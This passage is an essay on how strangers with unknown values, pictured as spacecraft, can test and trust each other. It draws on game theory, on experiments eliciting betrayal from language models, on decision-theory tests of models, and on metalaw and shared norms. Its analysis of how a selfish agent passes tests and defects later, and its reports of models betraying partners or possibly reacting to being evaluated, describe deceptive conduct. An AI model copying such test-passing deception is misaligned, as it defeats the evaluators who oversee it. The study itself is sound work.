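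Rahmani and colleagues also ran four of the models without probes. Probing helped in 16 of the 20 combinations of model and game, but it reduced the average distance by only 0.013. DeepSeek v4 Pro improved most, by 0.052, and GPT-5 improved by 0.013. GPT-5.4-mini and Gemma 4 31B improved very little on average, and in BattleSnake GPT-5.4-mini's distance was 0.11 greater with probes than without. The quality of the probes probably explains part of the difference between models. GPT-5 wrote a cautious snake that would survive long enough to show how the target behaved in many situations, while GPT-5.4-mini often wrote opponents that did nothing. But repeated runs of one model gave quite different results in three of the five games, so some of the small gains may be due to chance.

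Even an imperfect reconstruction helped models beat the target. In another experiment, five models wrote programs to play against 20 of the targets that the learners had reconstructed best. The programs won more often when the models had the reconstruction than when they had only the rules, and most often when they had the target's real code. The weaker models benefited most. Strangers therefore have a reason to hide how they decide as well as what they want.

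The learners did nearly as well without probes, which suggests that strangers could learn a lot just by watching each other. But these learners had about 100 recorded games to study, knew the rules, and could assume that the target was trying to win. Language models had also written the targets, so a learner's guesses about how such a program might work probably drew on similar training data, an advantage that strangers would lack.

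The targets also didn't adapt, hide their strategies or react to being probed, so a learner could try one probe after another without affecting later results. An unfamiliar craft might remember each test and treat a deliberate defection as a betrayal, which would make it risky to test how the craft responds to defection. The scoring also gives little weight to rare events. If a target cooperates in 99 positions out of 100 and betrays its partner in the other, a reconstruction that always cooperates has a distance of only 0.01, but it misses the betrayal, which is the move that matters most to a partner.

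### Asking an agent how it would decide

An observer that shares a language with an agent can ask what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem and similar cases. DTBench is a set of 537 multiple-choice questions for language models, most written by the decision theorist Caspar Oesterheld. It has 407 questions that test whether a model can reason correctly about such problems and 130 that ask about the model's own attitudes. Random guessing would get 40% of the reasoning questions right, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* that Claude Fable 5 got 98% right. Its attitudes are therefore unlikely to come from misunderstanding decision theory.

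In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues found that models with a better understanding of decision theory tended to agree more with evidential decision theory. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 confirms this for the company's recent models. Both understanding and agreement also increased when the models reasoned more before answering.

The models may favour functional decision theory rather than evidential decision theory, which usually gives the same answer on these questions. Anthropic examined 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 worked out what functional decision theory or a closely related theory would recommend. In 90 of them, it concluded that functional and evidential decision theory gave the same answer, and it always chose that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that functional decision theory gave the same answer as causal decision theory instead,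 and it chose that answer ten times.

One of those 12 cases concerned a blackmail letter. A perfect predictor sends the letter only if either there is a scandal and the agent will refuse to pay, or there is no scandal and the agent will pay. Paying costs $100 million and a scandal costs $150 million. An evidential reasoner pays, because paying would be proof that there is no scandal. Causal and functional reasoners refuse, because paying can't prevent a scandal. Mythos 5 also refused, but in its reasoning it named the paper the problem came from and that paper's answer, so it may have been repeating a published view. Anthropic adds that recognising it was being evaluated may have influenced the model.

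Some attitude questions also measure something other than a preference between theories. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* discusses a question about whether an AI assistant must warn a programmer when it notices that a program will learn to act more like a causal reasoner than an evidential one. Claude Opus 4.7 said no all four times. That counts as the causal answer, but someone who rejects causal decision theory could also think no warning is necessary.

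Changing the amounts of money can reveal more than asking the standard question. In *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, an informal check from early 2026, seven models all chose only the sealed box in Newcomb's problem. When the possible prize in that box fell from $1 million to $1,001, DeepSeek and Kimi switched to taking both. An evidential reasoner should also take both boxes at that prize unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time, so the two models may not have changed theories. Grok calculated that the sealed box was worth about $990 and both boxes about $1,010, but still chose only the sealed box, which suggests that it was not simply following the evidential calculation.

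The same check included a case in which a genetic defect causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself does no harm. A simple evidential reasoner avoids smoking because it would be evidence of the defect, while causal and functional reasoners smoke if they enjoy it. All six models that answered chose to smoke. Of the three theories in their simple forms, only functional decision theory recommends both smoking here and taking one box in the original problem. However, some philosophers argue that a more careful evidential reasoner would also smoke, and the check used very few answers from each model.

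### Whether answers predict play

Language models' answers to questions about their preferences have not predicted their play well. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) estimated models' preferences from their answers and used those estimates to predict their play in the last round of several games, when there are no later decisions to influence. In every game, every model got more for itself than its answers predicted, so an observer who trusted the answers would have expected less selfish play. This result concerns the models' values more than their decision procedures.

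There is less evidence about decision procedures. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports that language models could make some use of knowing that their partner was a copy, but only in games where both players benefit from making the same move. When the players needed to make different moves, knowing this could hurt, because both copies tended to follow the same rule. A model that takes one box in Newcomb's problem may therefore still play badly with a real copy.

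A model's answers about a game and its play may also come from different parts of its training. It can learn what philosophers recommend from text, but it may learn how to act from reinforcement learning. Anthropic mentions an argument that this could push models towards causal decision theory, because many reinforcement learning methods select actions that cause high reward. If so, a model could argue in conversation for cooperating with its copies but defect against them in a game.

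A model's play can depend on how the observer presents the game. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes an attempt to identify language models' strategies from their moves in repeated games. GPT-4o's most common strategy, at 34% of its play, was to repeat a move after a good result and change it after a bad one. Constant defection accounted for 10%. But the language of the instructions affected the results more than the choice of model. Constant defection was most common in Arabic, although the rules and payoffs were the same in every language. An observer who tested a model in only one language could mistake an effect of that language for the model's general way of deciding.

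An observer could turn Newcomb's problem into a game without a shared language. It could set one canister in the open next to a sealed container, which holds four more canisters only if the observer predicted that the craft would leave the open one behind. If all the canisters are equally valuable, an evidential reasoner leaves the open one whenever the observer's predictions are right more than 62.5% of the time. The craft would have to play several rounds to learn how accurate the predictions are. But a causal reasoner might also leave the open canister in the early rounds to influence later predictions, so only a round that the craft knows is the last would distinguish the two.

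## Can an agent pass the tests and defect afterwards?

An agent can pass any number of tests and defect afterwards if it expects to gain more by waiting than by defecting at once. An exploiter that suspects a test has a reason to cooperate until the test is over. How much a pass should reassure the observer depends on how many exploiters would do this, according to Bayes' rule:

odds of a reciprocator after a pass = odds before × (chance that a reciprocator passes ÷ chance that an exploiter passes)

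Suppose a spacecraft thinks another is equally likely to be a reciprocator or an exploiter, and the two then complete 20 practice exchanges without a defection. A reciprocator would always get this far. If exploiters defected at random one time in ten, only 12% of exploiters would, and the craft should raise its estimate that the other is a reciprocator from 50% to 89%. But if every exploiter planned to cooperate throughout the practice, they would all get this far too, and the estimate would stay at 50%, whether there were 20 exchanges or 2,000. If one exploiter in five was too impatient to wait and defected during the practice, while the rest cooperated throughout, the estimate would rise to 56%, and longer practice would not raise it further.

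The craft would learn much more from a defection than from cooperation, because a reciprocator defects first only by mistake. Tests of this kind can expose some exploiters, but an agent that passes could still be one.

### Why selfish agents imitate reciprocators

Game theorists have shown that ordinary self-interest can produce perfect imitation. If two selfish agents know that they will play the Prisoner's Dilemma exactly 1,000 times, both will defect in the last round because nothing follows it. Neither can then gain by cooperating in round 999, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. In experiments, however, people often cooperate for much of such a game.

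Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) explained this in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* by adding a small doubt about whether one of the players is selfish. The first player is selfish, and the second probably is too, but there is a small probability q that the second is a reciprocator that can only play Tit for Tat.

Consider a selfish agent that its partner thinks might be a reciprocator. The partner has just cooperated, and n rounds remain. At the standard payoffs, the agent compares two moves, counting only what it gets beyond the 1 point per round from mutual defection:

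- If it defects, it gains at most 2 points now. But a reciprocator would have cooperated, so the partner knows that the agent is selfish, and both defect from then on.
- If it cooperates, it loses at most 1 point now. Kreps and colleagues proved that it can then expect at least q(n − 2) − 5 extra points from the remaining rounds, because the partner has good reason to keep cooperating with a possible reciprocator.

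Cooperating is therefore better whenever q(n − 2) − 6 > 2, or when more than 8/q + 2 rounds remain. If q is 10%, that threshold is 82 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds the selfish agent will copy a reciprocator exactly for at least the first 918. If q is 1%, it will do so for at least the first 198. Kreps and colleagues note that these limits are loose, so cooperation may last longer. They also proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has an upper limit that depends on q but not on the length of the game.

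A small chance that one of two strangers is a reciprocator can make both behave well for a long time. This helps them if they want a modus vivendi, but it makes it hard for an observer to learn an agent's type. After 918 rounds of perfect cooperation, the partner should still think there is a 10% chance that the agent is a reciprocator, because a selfish agent would have made the same moves. The moves become informative only near the end, when a selfish agent may start to defect.

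A partner that learns by other means that an agent is selfish may still cooperate with it. Kreps and colleagues describe a case where the partner knows the agent is selfish, but the agent isn't sure the partner knows. The agent keeps imitating a cooperator, hoping to deceive the partner, and the partner acts as if deceived because it does better that way. To an outside observer, the two would seem to trust each other.

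Strangers are usually unsure of each other's preferences. In a second model, each player thinks there is a small chance that the other prefers mutual cooperation to betrayal. One equilibrium again has cooperation until the last few rounds, but others do not. As in a Stag Hunt, each agent will cooperate only if it expects the other to.

### An exploiter's choice over two rounds

A shorter game shows how the stakes affect when an exploiter defects. Suppose two craft make one exchange now and, with probability δ, a second one later. The standard payoffs are multiplied by s1 in the first exchange and s2 in the second. The exploiter's partner cooperates in the first exchange, and does so again in the second unless betrayed.

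| Exploiter's plan | First round | Second round | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defect at once | 3 × s1 | 1 × s2 | 3·s1 + δ·s2 |
| Wait | 2 × s1 | 3 × s2 | 2·s1 + 3δ·s2 |

The exploiter gains an extra s1 by defecting at once, or an extra 2·s2 by waiting if there is a second round. It therefore waits when 2δ·s2 is greater than s1. With equal stakes, it waits if δ is above one half. If the second stakes are four times the first, it waits if δ is above one eighth.

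An exploiter that cares less about later payoffs behaves as if δ were lower. Suppose half of all agents are exploiters, and their values of δ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Here is what first-round cooperation would tell the partner:

| First stakes | Second stakes | Exploiters that wait | Estimated chance of a reciprocator after cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | none | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 50% | 67% |
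| 2 | 4 | 75% | 57% |
| 1 | 4 | 88% | 53% |

Rising stakes expose impatient exploiters but not patient ones. The more steeply the stakes rise, the weaker the evidence that an agent who cooperates in the first round will keep cooperating. A small first stake, s1, still limits the damage from an early betrayal, since the victim gets 0 instead of the 1 × s1 it would get from mutual defection. Putting the larger stakes first makes the test most informative, but also makes an early betrayal most harmful.

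### Starting small

People often start a relationship with small stakes and raise them as trust grows. *Starting Small and Commitment*, by the economist Joel Watson, models two partners who set the stakes together and each decide when, if ever, to betray the other. In the best equilibria, they generally start small, the different types separate quickly, and two "good" types can cooperate no matter how pessimistic they are at first.

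This is consistent with the two-round calculation because a good type in Watson's theory need not be sincere. *Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) gives a version in which a manager sets the importance of an employee's projects, from 0 to 1. In each period the employee either cooperates or ends the relationship by betraying the manager. Suppose cooperating at full importance is worth 1 per period to the employee, and each period counts for 90% as much as the one before. Cooperating forever is then worth 10. Even a selfish employee will never betray the manager at full importance if doing so is worth only 8, so that employee is a good type, while one who could get 12 or 20 is a bad type.

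Suppose the current project has an importance of one half. The employee who could get 20 at full importance can get 10 by betraying the manager now. If the next project has full importance, waiting is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.5, so the employee waits. This employee will wait whenever the next project is more than about 6% more important than the current one, and the one who could get 12 will wait whenever it is more than about 2% more important. The manager therefore has to raise the importance slowly. When it stops rising, any remaining bad type has no further reason to wait.

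Starting small identifies the agents that would lose by continuing to cooperate. That is enough for a modus vivendi, which doesn't require sincerity. But it works only if the stakes have a known maximum and the temptation to defect stays proportional to them. A craft that expects its partner to run short of fuel next year may be waiting for a much larger gain from defecting than its partner has planned for.

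Andreoni and Samuelson (2006), in *Building rational cooperation*, tested a two-round game with 110 students, who each played it 20 times with different partners. In each round, a player could take some points or give the partner three times as many. The total at stake was fixed, but the share that fell in the second round varied:

| Share of stakes in second round | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in second round |
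|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 38% |
| 50% | 42% | 14% |
| 90% | 78% | 8% |

As the calculation predicts, players cooperated most in the first round when their behavior there was a poor guide to the second. In the games with something at stake in both rounds, 232 pairs cooperated fully in the first. In the second round, both players cooperated again in only 11% of these pairs, and both defected in 55%. Starting with small stakes made early cooperation less informative but still helped the players, since pairs earned the most in total when the second stakes were about one and a half to two times the first.

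### Altruism and reputation in human play

Some people would cooperate even with nothing to gain later, so not everyone who passes such a test is pretending. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1996), in *Cooperation without Reputation*, tried to separate this motive from cooperating for later gain. Students played a Prisoner's Dilemma for points that gave them a chance of winning a dollar. Each student had an 80% chance if both cooperated and a 35% chance if both defected. If only one defected, the defector had a 100% chance and the other player had none.

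In one group, 40 players met 20 different partners once each. The order of meetings ensured that no choice could affect how a later partner behaved, so nobody could gain from a good reputation. In the other group, 30 players practiced in single meetings and then played two ten-round games, each with one partner throughout.

The players in single meetings cooperated 38% of the time in their first ten meetings and 22% in their last ten. In the repeated games, the rates were 52% and 57%. The prospect of more rounds with the same partner evidently mattered, but it can't explain the cooperation in single meetings. Five of the 40 players in single meetings (12.5%) cooperated in more than half of their last ten, so Cooper and colleagues classed them as altruists.

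Neither reputation nor altruism alone explains the cooperation in the repeated games. The reputation theory predicts no cooperation in the last round, yet players cooperated in 14 of 60 final choices. In the version Cooper and colleagues calculated, cooperation should have started near 70% and fallen below 10% by the fifth round, but actual cooperation stayed above 50% through the ninth. Only three of the 30 pairs behaved entirely as the theory predicts. Altruism alone would require more than 70% of players to be altruists, and selfish players would then have a reason to imitate them.

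Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that the reputation theory was a good predictor in their experiment. Cooper and colleagues reply that this conclusion is based on average rates of cooperation, which can match the theory even when individual players don't follow it. A mixture of motives seems the best explanation. Chakraborty (2023), in *Motives Behind Cooperation in Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, allowed for both reputation building and other motives, and estimated that 40% to 49% of players were selfish, 36% to 45% valued mutual cooperation for its own sake, and 6% to 20% cared about the partner's payoff.

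An observer who tests people can start from such estimates. If about half of people have some unselfish reason to cooperate, trusting a stranger who passes is often reasonable, even if the test provides little evidence. Nobody has comparable estimates for agents of unknown origin.

### Games that invite betrayal

A tester can also give an agent a specific chance to betray a partner that trusts it. In *Fig*, Gu, Wang and Ouporov (2026) built a system that does this automatically for language models. A user describes a behaviour, such as betrayal, in ordinary words. The system picks suitable games from a catalogue of 135 or invents new ones, and changes the rules, the other players or the instructions so that the behaviour could be useful but isn't necessary.

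In one family of altered games, a trusting partner cooperates as long as the tested model promises to do the same. The model can build credibility over several rounds and then break its promise. In an invented game called Archive Custodians, a player can pledge to release an archive in return for support that reduces the giver's payoff, and later either share the archive or keep it. These games reproduce the exploiter's problem of deciding when to stop cooperating.

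Gu and colleagues produced 204 scenarios for six behaviours and ran each one three times with five models, among them GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Another language model read the records and judged whether the tested model had attempted the behaviour, including failed attempts. In a check on 57 cases, this kind of judge agreed with a human reviewer 86% of the time. For some scenarios, the researchers could also run a control game without the changes:

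| Behaviour | Scenarios | Episodes with an attempt | Change from control games, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | 50 | 79.6% | +14.7 (−2.7 to +35.1) |
| Betrayal | 38 | 49.7% | +9.4 (−15.2 to +31.9) |
| Average of all six | 204 | 45.2% | +10.9 (+4.2 to +18.1) |

The changes increased attempts on average across the six behaviours, but the evidence for cooperation and betrayal separately is weak. Only 16 cooperation scenarios and eight betrayal scenarios had controls. Many other scenarios had none because the change itself created the opportunity. The intervals for both cooperation and betrayal include zero, so the models may have betrayed their partners about as often in the control games.

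The instructions make the betrayal rate harder to interpret. Gu and colleagues told the models to "play to win the game" and did not tell them that this was an evaluation. If a model takes winning to mean finishing ahead of its partner, then at the standard payoffs it would value a lone defection at 3, being betrayed at −3, and mutual cooperation and mutual defection at 0 each. It would have no reason to cooperate except to set up a later betrayal. The instruction therefore supplies some of the values that a test game is supposed to reveal. A model that breaks a promise under this instruction may still keep promises in other settings, as a person who bluffs at poker may still keep to business contracts.

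When Gu and colleagues told the models to prioritize their final standing and explore the game for useful strategies, attempts at betrayal rose by 12.9 percentage points and attempts at cooperation fell by 2.3. Models given the same instruction also differed. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted betrayal 34.8 points more often than DeepSeek V4 Pro, but this may not reflect a difference in values, because GPT-5.6 Sol had some reasoning switched on and DeepSeek V4 Pro had none.

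In one trading game, Claude Haiku 4.5 was instructed to win. It accepted a two-stage deal and received its partner's concession in the first stage. It could then have kept the gain without giving anything back, but it carried out its own part and gave its commitment as the reason. This is some evidence of restraint, but an agent willing to wait for a better chance to exploit its partner might do the same if it expected further trades or suspected that someone would read the record.

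### What testers can do

Testers can make waiting to defect less useful by not announcing which opportunities are tests. Suppose an exploiter can gain 10 by betraying its partner in a real exchange, but gains nothing in a test and loses future trust worth 20. If it can't tell the two apart, betrayal benefits it on average only when fewer than a third of its opportunities are tests. Frequent tests therefore deter the exploiter. If tests are rarer, it has a reason to betray its partner but may be caught. Both effects depend on the exploiter being unable to recognise a test.

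Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, found a way to study last-round behavior without deceiving anyone. In each round of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, players chose one move for if it was the last round and one for if it wasn't, and then learned which it was. The player who moved second could also make each choice depend on the first player's move. A reputation builder returned cooperation only if the game continued, whereas a true reciprocator returned it in both cases. Most of the cooperation was reputation building.

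Two spacecraft could use the same method if each could bind itself to both choices in advance. The tested craft would also have to believe that the last round really was the last. If it expected the observer to report the result to others, it might still cooperate for the sake of its reputation.

The test's stakes also have to be large enough to tempt the agent to defect. In Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment, people cooperated more readily in the second round when little depended on it, and Chakraborty found more cooperation in the last round when payoffs had shrunk quickly over the game. An agent that returns a litre of water may not return a tankful. But the tester could lose whatever it stakes, so it should risk only what it can do without.

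Some exploiters may pass even good tests, so an observer also needs to limit the harm they can do. If a partnership has a known end, the observer can reduce the stakes gradually beforehand. Suppose the stakes are 10 and fall by 40% in each of the last ten exchanges. An exploiter that values later payoffs fully will keep waiting, because betraying in the next round would gain it an extra 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 times the current stakes, which is more than it would gain by defecting now. By the last exchange the stakes are only 0.06, so betrayal does almost no damage.

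The stakes must not fall by more than half each time, or the exploiter would defect before the next reduction. Less patient exploiters require a more gradual reduction. Those with a δ below one half would not wait even if the stakes stayed the same, so the partner has to expose them earlier, while the stakes are small. The plan also assumes that an exploiter can take only what its partner offers in each exchange. A craft that could seize the other's whole supply by force would have no reason to wait for the last canister.

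## Which terms could agents with different values both accept?

The golden rule, treating others as one would want to be treated, works best between agents that want the same things. Suppose two spacecraft shelter in the same crater. One has batteries that fail in the cold, and the other has superconducting circuits that fail in the heat. The first craft wants warmth, so if it follows the golden rule, it points its heater at the second and destroys it.

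The *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese classic more than two thousand years old, has a similar story. A sea bird landed near the capital of Lu, and the local ruler welcomed it with wine, meat and music, as he would an honoured guest. The bird was too frightened to eat and died within three days.

### Versions of the golden rule

The first craft could apply the rule more generally. It would not want a stranger to change its temperature without asking, so it should ask before changing a stranger's. It would then give the stranger the respect it wants for its own wishes, rather than the particular treatment it would enjoy. According to O'Neill (1998), in *Universalism in ethics*, some modern philosophers have moved in this direction by asking what an agent would want if its desires took account of other agents' desires, or if everyone adopted its principle.

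Another version tells the craft to do whatever the other would want. Or the craft could simply leave the other alone.

| Rule | What the first craft does | What it must know for this to work |
|---|---|---|
| Give the other what you would want | Heats the other craft | That the other wants the same things |
| Respect the other's wants as you would want it to respect yours | Offers heat, and stops if the other refuses | How the other accepts or refuses |
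| Give the other what it would want | Shades the other craft from the sun | What the other wants |
| Do not interfere | Keeps its heat away from the other | Which of its acts would reach the other |

Doing what the other would want requires the most knowledge, and that knowledge is hard to get because, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, the same behaviour can fit opposite values. Respecting the other's wants requires much less. The first craft could run its heater on low from a distance and watch whether the other comes closer or backs away, though it would have to assume that backing away means no.

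Non-interference is the least demanding term, because the craft can follow it without knowing what the other wants. It also limits the damage from a misunderstanding, but it rules out the benefits of cooperation, such as exchanging canisters.

Complete non-interference may also be impossible. Two craft in one crater will warm each other a little whatever they do. Freitas (1977), in *Metalaw and Interstellar Relations*, points out that merely knowing about an advanced civilisation could change the development of a less advanced one. To avoid this, the advanced civilisation would have to hide until it judged the other ready to find out.

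### Metalaw

In 1956, the American lawyer Andrew Haley proposed that people should treat extraterrestrials as the extraterrestrials want to be treated. Haley had worked in radio communications law since the 1930s and represented the American Rocket Society at the International Astronautical Congress, according to *Making Outer Space Legal* (2025). *Time* reported that he told the congress in Rome that people might meet "sapient beings different in kind" and should "do unto others as they would have done unto them". He called the law that would govern such meetings metalaw.

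Haley's rule works well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each craft wants the other's canister, so a craft that does what the other wants will release its own. If both follow the rule, each gets 2.

Haley's rule fails when the two craft want incompatible things from the same act. Suppose they share a sealed hangar with one thermostat. The craft that likes warmth turns it down for the other's sake, the craft that likes cold turns it back up, and this could go on forever. Bohlander (2021) argues in *Metalaw* that the rule's two commands cancel out, because each side must serve the other's wishes and may not insist on its own. He adapts an example in which extraterrestrials enslave and eat their defeated enemies and expect their human allies to join in. Under the rule, the humans must take part, but the extraterrestrials must also excuse them.

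The Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan developed metalaw further in *Relations with Alien Intelligences* (1970). He started from Immanuel Kant's categorical imperative, which tells an agent to act only on principles that it could want as laws for everyone. Freitas gives the example of a man considering murder, who can't want everyone to murder because he would be killed himself. Kant meant his principle to apply to any rational being, so it seemed a natural basis for law between species. Fasan derived eleven rules from it, with the most important first:

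1. Nobody may demand the impossible.
2. No race has to obey a rule if doing so would amount to suicide.
3. All intelligent races have equal rights in principle.
4. Each race may decide its own affairs.
5. Each must avoid harming the others.
6. Each is entitled to its own living space.
7. Each may defend itself against harmful acts.
8. Preserving one race matters more than developing another.
9. A race that causes damage must repair it.
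10. Races must keep their agreements.
11. Helping another race is a matter of ethics, and the law does not require it.

Most of these rules require less knowledge of what the other agent wants than Haley's does. The two craft in the crater could follow the sixth rule by dividing the crater in half, so that each controls the temperature on its own side. In the 1990s, Fasan proposed a shorter list with only a ban on harm, a right of self-defence and a right to living space.

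Kant's principle may be a poor foundation for these rules. Bohlander notes that Kant rejected it as a basis for the golden rule. Kant also concluded that a person must not lie to a murderer who asks where his victim is. Bohlander considers this conclusion far removed from practical ethics and from almost any criminal law. The rules could still be useful if agents had other reasons to accept them.

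A more serious problem is that the rules depend on what counts as harm, and nobody has the authority to decide that. *Xenology* quotes the space lawyer George Robinson asking who decides what counts as an injury. If either side decides alone, it imposes its own standard on the other. Bohlander argues that a race which considered itself harmed could claim self-defence under the seventh rule and combine this with the eighth to justify exterminating the other. In practice the two sides would have to compromise, but the rules don't explain how.

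Metalaw also assumes that the two sides are similar kinds of being. According to *Xenology*, Kant's principle can't govern relations between minds with very different orders of awareness, any more than it can govern relations between people and beehives. Korbitz (2010), in *The limits of Metalaw and the need for further elaboration*, adds that first contact may well be with an artificial intelligence, whereas metalaw assumed that extraterrestrials would be living beings. If such an intelligence is a program that can copy itself, it is hard to say how much living space it needs.

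Bohlander concludes that all such rules are guesses based on the one civilisation humans know, and that they are mainly useful for helping humans work out their own position before any contact. But agents that can't consult each other might agree on a few terms if each could predict what the other would consider obvious.

### Focal points and the participation effect

A focal point is an option that agents choose when they cannot communicate, because each expects the others to choose it. The economist Thomas Schelling made the idea famous. In *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal*, Critch (2026) uses it to look for moral norms that very different civilisations could all identify.

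Critch begins with a familiar example in which you have agreed to meet someone in Paris tomorrow during the day, but neither of you has named a place or time. Critch expects most readers to choose the Eiffel Tower at noon. You should be more confident in that choice if the phone network is down across the city, because you both then know that you are both guessing. If you have only lost your own phone, the other person may be waiting at a place named in a message you never saw.

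Now suppose ten strangers join in, and everyone tries to end up in the largest group. Critch argues that this should make you more confident. For example, if each person independently has a 60% chance of choosing the Eiffel Tower and a 40% chance of choosing Notre-Dame, the tower attracts the larger group 65% of the time with three people, 75% with 11 and 98% with 101. Someone who dislikes walking and will go only if at least 70% sure would stay at home in the group of three but set out in the group of 11. When people realise that others will also set out, they have even more reason to go. Critch calls this feedback the participation effect.

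A larger group helps only if the guesser knows what kind of people are in it. If the Eiffel Tower's true share is 40%, a group of 101 will almost certainly gather at Notre-Dame. One Parisian who read the essay thought first of the square in front of Notre-Dame, and found that Google's Gemini suggested the Eiffel Tower when asked in English and the square when asked in French.

### A question for every civilisation

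Critch then imagines putting a moral question to members of every kind of intelligent civilisation that could plausibly exist. Each must answer "good" or "bad" without conferring, knowing that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. Critch calls that answer the cosmic Schelling answer. It is a prediction about how agents would play this guessing game, so it doesn't by itself establish that anything is right or wrong. "Bad" also means only that something counts against an act, and other considerations could outweigh it.

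The main example is stealing, which Critch defines roughly as taking resources from within another agent's boundaries without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. The argument has four steps:

- It is easy to imagine a civilisation that condemns stealing, because anything that makes plans needs some of its resources to stay under its control. Even a cell dies if its chemical pathways interfere with each other too much.
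- It is hard to imagine a civilisation that openly approves of stealing. Each part of it would have to spend heavily on guarding its supplies from all the others.
- This difference is easy to notice, so each respondent can expect the others to notice it too.
- Since everyone wants to match, they answer "bad", and the expectation that others will do so makes that answer safer still.

The first two steps apply to individuals, groups and civilisations. Critch argues that norms that help at every scale tend to support larger populations, so more of the respondents will come from civilisations that hold them.

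The second example is trade that helps each side survive, grow or reproduce. Resources rarely start out where they are most useful, so some exchange almost always helps. A civilisation that discouraged it would deprive its own parts of what they need. Trade can harm outsiders, but Critch asks only whether it is good with everything else equal, and concludes that "good" is the more likely answer.

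Together, these answers suggest two terms for the spacecraft: take nothing without permission, and trade when both gain. Neither term depends on whether a craft prefers heat or cold.

Simple arguments may still point to the wrong answer. Critch imagines that 10% of respondents answer "good" for a simple reason, 20% answer "bad" for a simple reason, and 70% answer "good" for a reason too complex for humans to follow. Humans would see only the simple reasons and might wrongly guess "bad".

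### Recognising, endorsing and following a norm

An agent recognises a norm if it can tell which answer others would converge on. It endorses the norm if it tells itself or others that the norm is good, and follows it if it acts accordingly. Critch distinguishes these because an agent can do one without the others. In some communities where Critch grew up, everyone knew that "bad" was the expected answer about sex before marriage, but most people were having it anyway.

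An exploiter could recognise and endorse the norm against stealing as easily as a reciprocator could, so hearing the other craft condemn theft is little evidence of which type it is. The shared norm is still useful because it gives both craft the same idea of what would break their agreement.

One reader of the essay suggested that if civilisations had to choose between their own morality and the cosmic answer, the obvious choice would be their own. Critch claims only that agents should give cosmic norms some weight, not that those norms should override everything else.

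### Whether the argument projects human intuitions

The respondents are imaginary, so Critch may be attributing human opinions to them. Critch responds that the argument is based on what a civilisation needs to function, not on guesses about what particular aliens would like. This is a reasonable answer for very general norms, since almost any agent with plans would want to keep some control over its resources.

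But much of the agreement comes from Critch's definition of stealing, which excludes predation and parasitism when they are a stable pattern that everyone expects. A craft from a civilisation that has always lived by raiding could agree that stealing is bad and still take the water, because it could say that its raids are expected and so are not theft.

The researcher Wei Dai objected that stealing might not be a moral issue for some civilisations. For example, Wei Dai often stops AI coding agents that are going in the wrong direction and takes back their resources, and those agents do the same to agents under them. A civilisation whose members all served one central intelligence might work this way throughout. It might think that asking permission wastes resources, or never consider the question. Critch replied that if the controller intervenes constantly, it may make more sense to treat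 the whole system as one agent. Critch also pointed out that everyone in the guessing game faces the question, whether or not they would have thought of it.

This explains how such a civilisation could answer the question, but the spacecraft need norms that both would apply unprompted. If the other craft has never dealt with an agent outside its own system, it may not see a canister as belonging to anyone.

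Another reader objected that many groups forbid stealing from members but allow it from outsiders, and would therefore find the question badly framed and want to answer separately for each case. Critch replied that two groups also belong to a larger system, which suffers when they steal from each other, just as a group suffers when its members steal from each other. A group that robs outsiders could recognise this without changing its behaviour. Critch conceded that "outsiders" might win if the question were whether it is better to steal from insiders or outsiders.

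The reply is convincing for groups that deal with each other regularly, such as trading nations. It is much weaker for two craft that meet once, because there may be no larger system whose survival depends on how they behave. A civilisation could also grow by robbing neighbours that can't resist, and the same reader noted that laws are harder to enforce at larger scales. Peaceful sharing among the parts of an unfamiliar craft would therefore reveal little about how the craft treats strangers.

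### Bostrom's cosmic host

Strangers might have more reason to follow shared norms if someone powerful cared about those norms. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. Its members could be advanced civilisations, superintelligent AI systems, gods, or the operators of a computer simulation in which humans live. Bostrom thinks a host probably exists, because several independent theories would each imply one. For example, if the universe is infinite, we would expect it to contain infinitely many advanced civilisations.

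The host's members might develop common norms in several ways. Their values might converge as their technology advances, or they might negotiate with neighbours. Members too far apart to communicate might predict each other's choices and adjust their own.

Bostrom gives practical and moral reasons to respect such norms. The host might be able to affect what happens to those who break them. A guest has some reason to follow a house's rules, even if they seem odd, and a passenger in a shared sleeping compartment has some reason to leave the window open if everyone else has asked for it. If there are objective moral truths, much more advanced minds may also know them better than humans do.

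A host could be a third party that cares how the two spacecraft treat each other, which metalaw lacks. But both craft would have to believe in the host and agree about what it wants. Bostrom expects a good cosmic citizen to be cooperative and modest, but says little about specific norms. He lists several ways the host might count votes, such as one per civilisation, one per unit of energy, or more for older civilisations. These could produce very different norms, and a newcomer would have no obvious way to find out which applied.

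The practical argument depends on five further assumptions. Advanced agents must reason in comparable ways, be able to coordinate, and have lasting preferences about places they don't control. Others must be able to discover those preferences and have a reason to act on them. If each assumption were 70% likely given the ones before it, the probability that all five hold would be about 17%.

*ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* (2026) reports an attempt to study this idea with language models. ECL stands for evidential cooperation in large worlds, the proposal that distant agents who reason alike can cooperate without contact. In 30 moral scenarios, models chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following cosmic norms. They chose first without special instructions, and then with a "constitution" written on the assumption that a host is 90% likely to exist.

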